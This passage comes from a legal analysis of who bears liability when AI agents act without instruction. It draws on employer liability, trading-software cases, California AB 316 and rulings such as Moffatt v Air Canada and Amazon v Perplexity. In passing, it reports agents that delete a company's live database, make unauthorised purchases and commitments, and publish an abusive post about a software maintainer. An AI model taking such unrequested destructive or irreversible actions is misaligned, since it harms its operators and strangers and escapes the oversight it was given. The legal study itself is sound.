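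One reply to Oliver is that the control test also covers an employer who has the right to control the work but does not use it. A trucking company that never checks on its drivers still employs them. An operator who writes the configuration file, chooses the permissions and can stop the agent at any time has more power over the agent's methods than any customer has over a plumber's. Heyneman could not supervise the negotiations while he slept, but the test is whether he could have required the agent to ask him first. He resembles an employer if the product allowed that. If the supplier had fixed the settings and he could not change them, the supplier had more of the control and Yao's view is more persuasive.

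Even if the agent were treated as a true contractor, the operator could still be liable in some cases. Someone who hires a contractor can be liable for choosing an incompetent one, or for harm the contractor causes while doing some kinds of especially dangerous work.

It can still be hard to tell who controls an agent when several companies supply its parts. Lior would decide case by case, looking for whoever was best able to monitor and direct the agent. Lior expects this to be the developer more often while a product is new and the operator more often once it is widely used. Kolt would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Evidence would include who had seen the safety test results and who could alter the agent. The ability to prevent harm is a good guide, and a better one than the ability to pay, because judging by wealth could make a rich developer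 pay for an operator's recklessness.

### No wages, no assets and no fear of dismissal

An AI agent cannot pay damages, which strengthens the case for holding the operator liable. One purpose of respondeat superior is to protect victims when an employee can't pay, and Lior observes that AI agents never can. The difference matters more to the operator, who can't recover any of the money from software as an employer could, in principle, from a human employee.

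Dismissal, fines and prison don't deter software either. Kolt concludes that the bonuses and penalties usually used to control human agents don't readily work on AI agents. Programming an agent to care about its own money might backfire by creating the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Kolt adds that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence, which bonuses would not fix.

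This is a serious objection to expecting the law to influence the agent, but a much weaker one to holding the operator liable, because respondeat superior also influences the employer, who decides whom to hire, how to train them and how closely to watch them. With no employee to deter, the operator's incentives matter more. Lior prefers strict liability to negligence partly because courts applying a negligence rule consider only whether the operator was careful enough. Under strict liability, an operator also has to consider whether the agent is worth running so often, or at all.

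### Harm that nobody foresaw

An employer is liable for careless selection and supervision only if the harm was foreseeable. Kolt doubts that this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. An operator could say that nobody told the agent to act as it did and that nobody could have predicted it would.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) replies that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the precise way it happens need not be. One of the cases it cites is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left an open manhole in Edinburgh surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was burned in an explosion. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough. The paper argues that published incidents have similarly put operators on notice that agents exceed their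 instructions and do irreversible things, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk.

This seems right for deleted data, unwanted purchases and false accusations, which have all happened often enough to be familiar. An operator has a better argument if nobody has reported that kind of harm before. Yao also objects that foreseeability this general shows that somebody owed a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault among the user, the developer and everyone else.

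### What the lack of an instruction is worth

The doctrine of employer liability transfers fairly well to AI agents, apart from its exceptions for frolics and independent contractors, which transfer badly. If an injured outsider claims compensation, an operator with the right to control the agent should therefore gain almost nothing by proving that the agent had no instruction to do the harmful act. The act is within scope if the agent was doing its assigned work, even if it broke a rule. A court that refuses to extend strict liability to software can still ask whether the operator was careless in choosing, equipping or supervising the agent.

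The lack of an instruction helps the operator more in a contract dispute. It helps to show that the agent had no actual authority, although the operator must also show that the task did not imply that authority. If the operator shows both, the other party has to rely on apparent authority or ratification. Heyneman could use the claim this way to dispute the sponsorship.

The absence of an instruction can also limit punishment. Many American courts award punitive damages against an employer only if the employer authorised or ratified the act, was reckless in employing the person, or had given them a managerial role. By analogy, an operator who neither ordered nor approved a malicious post might have to compensate the victim without paying punitive damages. If a claim requires proof that the operator personally intended the harm, it may fail if the operator gave no instruction, unless other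 evidence shows that they wanted the result.

No court has to accept the analogy behind these conclusions, and legislation can displace it, as California's AB 316 does by barring the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The analogy still helps identify which facts to investigate. In a claim by the rental firms, PocketOS would do better to show how it chose, restricted and supervised the agent than to prove again that nobody asked for the deletion.

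## Compare the agent with a trading program that misfires

Trading programs are in one respect a closer comparison than employees, because they are also software. For decades they have made trades that nobody at the firms running them wanted. The outcome rarely depends on whether a person asked for the trade. Usually the firm bears the loss, and an exchange cancels only trades at extreme prices. But in some disputes over mistakes, and in fraud prosecutions, courts do need to know what a person knew or intended, and they have had to decide whose knowledge or intent counts.

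### Knight Capital kept its losses

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it made 45 minutes of unintended trades that cost it more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, investigated. Its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

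Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Power Peg, an old feature of the router, relied on a counter to stop it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker in each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

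Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. When flagged orders reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg without a working counter, so it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Staff tried to fix the problem while the router was still connected to the market, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven good servers, which spread the fault to them.

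The Daily Maverick reported that the New York Stock Exchange agreed to cancel trades in only six stocks, where the price was at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. Knight had to honour the rest. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, as saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes".

Knight also paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have the wrong price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must also describe these controls in writing and review them regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

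The SEC charged Knight with lacking these controls and never suggested that anyone had wanted the trades. It called the violation willful, which in securities law means only that a person knew what they were doing, whether or not they knew it broke a rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. Knight could have truthfully said that nobody told the router to buy those shares, but this would not have changed who bore the loss or whether Knight had broken the rule.

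Some of the SEC's criticisms of Knight would also apply to an AI agent's operator. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Crane's written rules at PocketOS had the same weakness. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading. It fixed the system responsible but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. An operator who responds to an agent's first serious mistake by adding a sentence to the prompt is open to the same criticism.

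### Cancelling a trade without deciding who was to blame

The cancellations in Knight's six stocks followed "clearly erroneous execution" rules. FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, has its own version for off-exchange trades in listed shares. FINRA's *11891. General* defines a clearly erroneous trade, without reference to fault, as one with an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security.

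FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* allows an official to cancel a trade if its price differs from a reference price, normally that of the last sale before it, by at least the threshold in the rule's table.

| Reference price | Market hours, for shares without price bands | Outside market hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
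| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |

If an event affects 20 or more securities within five minutes, the threshold rises to 30 per cent, because reopening so many trades would itself disrupt the market. Most listed shares now have price bands, moving upper and lower limits meant to prevent extreme trades, so FINRA has not reviewed most trades made during market hours since October 2022.

The time limits are short. A FINRA official normally has to act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade or, in extraordinary circumstances, by the start of trading the next day. One exchange's rule, in a filing the SEC published, gave a firm 30 minutes from the trade to request a review.

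The rules are based on price because trading is so fast. Both sides of a trade can see the price and the time, but neither can see inside the other's software, and the buyer may have resold the shares within seconds. The SEC took more than 14 months to establish what had gone wrong at Knight and settle the case. If a malfunction alone were enough to undo a trade, a firm could also wait to see whether the trade made money and report a fault only if it didn't.

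Exchanges have applied similar tests to very different failures. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed, they cancelled trades at prices 60 per cent or more away from the last price before the fall, which affected 286 securities, according to the SEC. They had to choose that figure after the event, and regulators then had thresholds set in advance. The New York Stock Exchange later failed to run some of its opening auctions, which was its own fault rather than the traders'. It also cancelled trades according to their time and their distance from a reference price, Markets Media reported.

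The cause matters in one part of FINRA's rule. FINRA will cancel a trade that falls outside the price bands because of a firm's technology, but a firm that requests this must certify that it had a "bona fide technological or systems issue". This certification is the closest these rules come to an autonomy claim. A firm can use it only when the price is already outside the bands, so blaming the software doesn't help someone who merely regrets a purchase.

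A similar rule for shopping agents could let a buyer cancel any purchase at more than twice the usual price if they asked within an hour. Applying it wouldn't require anyone to read the prompt. The rule might cover a case Riedl and Desai mention, in which an agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. But they also point out that during a bird flu outbreak, an agent has to weigh a high price against not getting any eggs. The reference price would have to move with the market, as it does for shares, and somebody would have to publish it.

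### Contracts that no human read

Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, told its users that filled orders were irreversible, but later cancelled 13 trades. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether the law of mistake could excuse this.

In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the buy and sell orders on its exchange. Over the next six days, the supply of orders ran down. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who traded with borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software offered ether at 10 bitcoin each when it had too little market data. The customers paid about 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin,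 and B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party actually knew of the mistake. If the other party only should have known, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that party behaved unconscionably. In this case, two programs had made the contracts, and no human knew about them until later. The trial judge therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew when he wrote the software. This made sense because the software was deterministic. The same input always produced the same output, so the software did only what Boonen had programmed it to do.

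The Court of Appeal accepted that approach but extended the period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, someone who discovered a mistake after writing a program could leave it running to exploit the mistake. The test was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his price, and was acting to take advantage of that. The court found that he had chosen 10 bitcoin mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if the exchange ran out of orders. Four of the five judges therefore held that the trades were binding and that Quoine had broken its contract. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the trades.

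Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, objected that this test ignored what had happened in the market. Boonen could hardly have known in advance that a breakdown would lead to a particular trade. Mance, who wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known the circumstances. He had good evidence for his answer, since Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have set the trades aside because nobody else had yet acquired rights that depended on them.

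The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent, because the agent's output isn't fixed by rules a programmer wrote. Whoever trained the model behind Heyneman's agent was not thinking about sponsorships in Davos, and Heyneman was asleep. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The part of the test that covers later knowledge is easier to apply. An operator who reads the log halfway through a negotiation, sees that the other side has made a mistake and lets the agent continue should count as knowing about the mistake.

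Mance's test seems more useful for agents because it doesn't require anyone to identify the person whose state of mind matters. But it only helps when the error is obvious. Nothing reported about the Davos case suggests that 24,000 francs was an absurd price for a sponsorship, so the businessman had no clear reason to think he was dealing with a malfunction.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, also covers contracts made by software. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without review by an individual. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or what terms they agreed to. Heyneman therefore can't escape the sponsorship merely by showing that he never saw its terms.

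He can still argue that the agent's promise was not his. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made through electronic agents only where the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The official comment to the uniform act treats programs as tools, whose users are generally responsible for the results. It also says that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

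The uniform act also deals with errors, in section 10, but that section mainly protects the person dealing with someone else's automated system. Suppose someone buying from a company's system types 100 instead of 10. They can cancel if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, provided they promptly report it, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have not benefited from them. An operator whose own agent orders 100 items instead of 10 doesn't get this protection.

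Such an operator may have another option if both sides agreed in advance on a security procedure to detect errors. A party who followed the procedure can cancel a transaction if the other party did not follow it and would have caught the error by doing so. If Heyneman and the organisers had agreed that any commitment above 1,000 francs needed confirmation by telephone, and the organisers had skipped their call, he could have relied on this rule. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies.

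### Reading intent from the design

Some accusations do require proof of what the person behind the program intended. Spoofing, a crime in the United States since 2010, means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can accept it, usually to mislead other traders about supply or demand. In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the conviction of a commodities trader whose software had placed and cancelled the orders.

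Coscia's programs ran for about ten weeks in 2011. They would place a small order to sell copper contracts, for example, slightly above the market price, then much larger orders to buy at rising prices, which made demand look strong. Once the small order had sold, the programs cancelled the large ones and repeated the process in reverse to buy the contracts back more cheaply. A full round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million and received a three-year prison sentence.

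Coscia argued that his orders were real because other traders could accept them while they were open. To convict him, the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The best evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who had designed the programs. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The programs cancelled the large orders after a fixed time, usually measured in milliseconds, when someone accepted part of one, or as soon as the small order was complete.

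The trading records fitted Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Just 0.57 per cent of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent of those from other high-speed traders. The court said that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that the evidence as a whole was enough. In an earlier deposition, Coscia's explanation for why only the large orders had these safeguards was, "That's just how it was programmed." Because he had commissioned the program, its design was evidence against him.

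An AI agent's configuration file and prompts could be used as evidence, as Coscia's specification was, and an engineer who set the agent up could testify, as Park did. An instruction to place large orders and withdraw them before anyone accepts would be strong evidence against the operator. The case is harder if the operator only asks the agent to make money trading copper, and the agent starts placing and cancelling large orders on its own. The instructions would then not mention a decoy, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the operator intended one, unless the operator had noticed the pattern and let it continue.

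The same court confirmed in August 2025 that spoofing is fraud, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders. Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* summarises the decision. A spoofing case still requires proof of intent, so a duty to maintain controls is more useful against the copper trader, because a regulator can enforce it without showing that anyone wanted the orders.

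### What agents could borrow from markets

The market access rule already covers brokers whose customers direct their own trading under the broker's identification. If such a customer trades through an AI agent, the broker still needs controls on the orders. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that AI agents may exceed what their users intended and that their multi-step reasoning can make results hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do and decide where a human should supervise them. A licensed broker who operates an agent would therefore have trouble claiming that the agent's autonomy was a surprise.

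Outside finance, the closest equivalent to a broker is often the company that gives an agent access to something valuable. A payment provider could refuse any transaction above a limit set by the operator, and a hosting company could delay deleting a live database. These controls work even when nobody can predict what the model will do, because they act on the payment or deletion itself. Promises like the one in the Davos case are harder to control, because an agent can make them in an ordinary email.

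Operators could also adopt the procedures Knight lacked. They could have a second person check an agent's permissions before it starts, send its error messages to someone who reads them, and decide in advance when to disconnect it. None of these steps requires the agent to follow written rules as a trading program does. Knight's router followed written rules and was still unpredictable in practice, because nobody there realised that the old code was still on the eighth server.

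Written rules matter more when a court is working out what somebody intended. In *Coscia*, the program contained the cancellation conditions because the defendant had asked for them. An AI model contains no comparable line of code, and the same prompt may lead to a different action next time.

Markets also have a neutral record, because an exchange timestamps every order and neither party to a trade can change the exchange's copy. For agents, an outside company often holds part of such a record, as Railway did when it received the request to delete PocketOS's data. More services could keep and share these records, and tamper-evident logging could make an operator's own records harder to alter. Exchange data has limits, though. It could show that Coscia cancelled his orders, but the court also relied on Park's testimony about why.

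In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes using blockchains (shared digital ledgers) to give agents several market-like features. Each agent would sign its messages with a cryptographic key, special hardware would confirm which code had run, and a program would hold payments in escrow until the agreed conditions were met. Signatures would help establish which agent sent a message, and the hardware check could rule out a secret change to the software, but neither would by itself show what the operator had asked for.

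Escrow could allow a short period to cancel mistaken purchases, but only if someone built that in. Software that releases money automatically once its conditions are met could complete a mistaken deal just as Quoine's exchange did. Xu also wants agents to have identities independent of any human operator and to stake their reputations instead of assets. That would make attribution harder. A stockbroker's licence is useful because it leads to a firm that a regulator can question and fine, but an operator could abandon an agent with a bad reputation and start another.

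A price benchmark works for flights, groceries and other goods with many comparable sales. An abusive blog post or the deletion of a year's lecture notes has no reference price, so somebody has to judge the act itself. Cancellation also works only for some actions. An exchange can reverse a trade by correcting its accounts, and Railway restored PocketOS's database, but nobody can make readers forget a false accusation or recover every copy of a leaked file.

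Most people an agent could harm, unlike traders, also haven't agreed to anything. The firms that traded with Knight had chosen to use an exchange and accepted its rules on cancellation, and some of them gained from Knight's mistake. The matplotlib maintainer had no dealings with the operator whose agent attacked him. Rules like those of an exchange could work between companies that let their agents negotiate with each other, because the companies can agree on limits, records and cancellation periods beforehand. When an agent harms a stranger, the most useful precedent is the market access rule, under which Knight had to answer for its controls regardless of what it had intended.

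## Check what statutes and rulings already say

In California, a defendant whose AI allegedly caused harm cannot answer a lawsuit by saying that the AI acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Elsewhere, courts mostly have to apply older laws to agents, with a few rulings to guide them. The claim that an AI acted on its own has done badly so far in civil cases, but it could do much better in a criminal trial, because many crimes require proof of intent.

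### California's AB 316

Under California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This rule covers operators as well as developers. Defendants may still present other defences, evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

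Legislators acted early against the defence that an AI acted on its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called it a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably fail. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, didn't want to wait for the courts to confirm this, complaining that they had taken 25 years to decide that ordinary product liability law applied to Amazon's marketplace.

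The version before the Senate committee in June 2025 contained only the ban. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a court might read it as excluding any evidence about the AI, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present rebuttal evidence. On 2 September the Senate added much of that reassurance to the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both groups as opponents that day.

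TechNet had also warned that the bill would create strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill did not change the basis for liability, and the text supports that answer. A plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant was careless. Even so, according to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), Senate budget analysts thought that removing a defence might help plaintiffs win and encourage more of them to sue.

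AB 316 mainly affects causation. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability because an independent event came between the carelessness and the harm. Under AB 316, a defendant can't treat the AI's own decision as that event. The California Assembly analysis gives the example of a company, XYZ Corp., that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A self-driving car using the software meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up and injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to prove that skipping the tests was careless and was a substantial factor in the injury. XYZ can't argue in its defense that the software chose to accelerate, but it can argue that the carmaker should have fitted a manual override.

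An operator can still make similar arguments. Suppose a rental firm sued PocketOS for negligence in California over its lost bookings, and neither their contract nor the limits on suing for purely financial loss barred the claim. PocketOS could not defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the data on its own. It could still try to show that it took reasonable care, and that nobody would have expected a token for managing web domains to allow the deletion of a database. It could also blame Railway for issuing such a token, or the rental firm for not keeping a copy of its bookings. The agent's log would be evidence on several of these points, so the rule gives PocketOS no reason to withhold it.

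Blaming Railway might not reduce what the rental firm receives. In California, defendants who share the fault for an injury are generally each liable for all of the victim's economic losses. PocketOS might have to pay the whole amount and then recover part of it from Railway.

The hard cases will be those in which the operator says nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The California Assembly analysis describes this as an argument the bill "seeks to foreclose", but the section expressly preserves evidence about foreseeability. The final text deserves more weight, because the Assembly's judiciary committee had already used that phrase in the spring, before the Senate added the list of preserved defences. A sensible way to apply the section would be to follow *Hughes v Lord Advocate* and let an operator show that this kind of harm was unexpected. Showing only that AI is unpredictable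 should not be enough, because accepting that argument would bring back the defence the legislature abolished.

The section's wording is also slightly odd. It mentions evidence about causation and foreseeability as part of "any other affirmative defense", which the defendant would normally have to prove, even though plaintiffs normally have to prove causation. Nothing in the legislative analyses suggests that anyone meant to change this, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee assumed that plaintiffs would still have to prove causation.

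AB 316 also makes Yao's proposal about drift hard to use in California. Yao would excuse a user whose agent had abandoned every human goal, but that means pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which AB 316 doesn't allow as a defense. The user would have to argue instead that they had been careful or that the developer was at fault. A claim of prompt injection is safer because it blames a third party, whose fault remains relevant.

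The rule covers only civil actions, not prosecutions. It probably doesn't stop Heyneman from disputing the Davos sponsorship. The organisers would have to prove that he agreed to a contract, and he would be denying part of their case by saying he never authorised one.

### The airline's chatbot

The best-known ruling on an autonomy claim came from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, required him to apply before the flight, so Air Canada refused the discount.

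In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that Moffatt should have followed the link. The tribunal also understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

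Moffatt won because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. He did not have to show that anyone had told the chatbot to misstate the policy, and presumably nobody had.

The decision is a weak precedent because the tribunal doesn't bind other courts, even in British Columbia. The chatbot also only gave information on its owner's website. An agent that sends messages from a user's account or deletes files on another company's server is harder to describe as part of a website. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether a company that had taken reasonable care would also be liable. But its answer to the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity doesn't depend on those facts. Air Canada never explained why it should not be responsible for what its representatives told customers, and an operator who makes the same argument about an agent will have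 to give that explanation.

### Software that rejects job applicants

*Mobley v Workday*, a case in the federal trial court for Northern California, concerns decisions an employer hands over to another company's software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. He says the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his employer and that its customers made the decisions.

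In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of the case to continue. Federal employment laws also cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, whose tools recommended some applicants and rejected others. Lin saw no good reason to distinguish software's decisions from people's, since doing so could "gut" the discrimination laws. The agent in her analysis was Workday, the company, and she did not treat its software as a legal person.

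The surviving claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claim because Mobley had not alleged enough to show that Workday meant to discriminate. Workday could therefore lose even if it proved that nobody told the software to reject older applicants.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. Neither that ruling nor the earlier one was final, and Lin did not decide in either whether the tools discriminated or how to divide responsibility between Workday and the employers.

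### Who enters a website when an agent shops there

Perplexity, an AI company, has had more success than Air Canada, but it argued almost the opposite. Its Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for a user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and in November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity argued that the Assistant could not operate entirely on its own and relied on the user's directions and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Perplexity also argued that any intention to enter Amazon's password-protected pages was the user's.

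In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop while Amazon's case against it continued. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally "accessed" its computers without permission. The judges decided Amazon was unlikely to prove this because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the computers with the Assistant's help.

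Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the court reached this result by tracing where the data went. Comet runs on the user's computer and loads Amazon's pages there. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

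The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, and that word refers to people and organisations. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity enter the site.

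The choice between user and company was less obvious than the outcome suggests. At the hearing, Stockopedia reported, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", and that Perplexity then went in. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, thinks the court was right legally and technically, because users operate the tool. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog on which McCarthy wrote, is less satisfied. He expects courts to examine what each supplier does to help its users, and to treat some suppliers as the real actor once they cross a line that nobody has yet defined. He also asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate them through its terms of service.

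The judges kept the ruling narrow, writing that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result could differ for agents that have more autonomy or connect more directly to a website. For example, if one of OpenAI's Dots connects to a shop from a computer that OpenAI hosts, OpenAI could not simply rely on the argument that helped Perplexity.

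The case is still open. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal on 18 August, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had filed an amended complaint by 21 September and now says that Perplexity's own servers contradict something Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit. In August the court only predicted who would probably win on the evidence it had, so new evidence about how the Assistant works could change the result.

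The decision is little help when an agent goes somewhere its user never mentioned. The judges could say the user accessed Amazon because the user had sent the Assistant there. But if an agent looking for a cheap kettle broke into a seller's private database, the user would not have intended to enter it. A company that provided the agent, as Perplexity did, might not have accessed it either. The agent can't break the CFAA because it is not a person, so possibly nobody would have violated that law.

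### Guidance from regulators

Operators should also expect questions from regulators. Ferguson's remark that audit trails had contradicted companies' autonomy claims suggests that the FTC would ask for the logs, though it doesn't bind a court or even the rest of the Commission.

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the FTC can prove deception without proving that anyone meant to deceive. A company could therefore break the law if its AI sales agent invents a discount, even if no one told the agent to. But to obtain civil penalties when a company breaks an FTC rule, the agency generally has to show that the company knew, or should be taken to have known, that its conduct was prohibited.

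Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and assumes that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. It recommends that they limit an agent's tools and access before starting it, and identify which actions a person must approve, such as payments or irreversible deletions. It also recommends that they test and monitor the agent, and tell its users what it can do.

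A victim can't sue an operator merely for ignoring voluntary guidance. But when a court has to decide what a reasonably careful operator would have done, published guidance is useful evidence. An operator that let an agent delete live data without approval would have to explain why it had not taken a precaution that a government had recommended. The framework would be less persuasive against a private individual, since it is mainly meant for organisations.

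### Crimes that require intent

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked how claims that require intent, such as fraud, would apply when an AI causes the harm, and left the question open. The question is harder in criminal law, where the prosecution must prove the required state of mind beyond reasonable doubt.

In criminal law, a person acts intentionally if they mean to do the act or bring about the result, and knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing or practically certain of the result. They act recklessly if they consciously ignore a serious and unjustified risk, and negligently if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. An operator who truthfully says that nobody wanted or expected the agent's act is denying intent and knowledge, but may still have been reckless or negligent.

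The table applies this to some common charges and claims under American law.

| Charge or claim | State of mind the accuser must prove | Effect if nobody wanted or expected the act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access under the CFAA | Intentional access | Usually defeats the charge |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Usually defeats the charge, unless the operator learned of the lie and went on using it |
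| A crime defined by recklessness | Awareness of a serious risk | No defence if the operator knew of the risk and ignored it |
| Defamation of a private person | At least negligence about whether the statement was true | No defence if the operator should have checked |
| Negligence | None, because the test is reasonable care | No defence to carelessness |
| Disparate-impact discrimination | None | Irrelevant to liability |

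The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but only for someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. A prosecutor therefore can't prove that offence just by showing that an operator ignored the risk of their agent breaking in. In Britain, the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires the defendant to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised.

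Some civil claims face the same difficulty. A company that sues under the CFAA must prove the same intentional access as a prosecutor, though to a lower standard. If nobody ordered the intrusion, the victim would usually do better to sue for negligence, arguing that the operator gave the agent too much access or failed to watch it. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so the victim may need to show property damage or rely on a contract.

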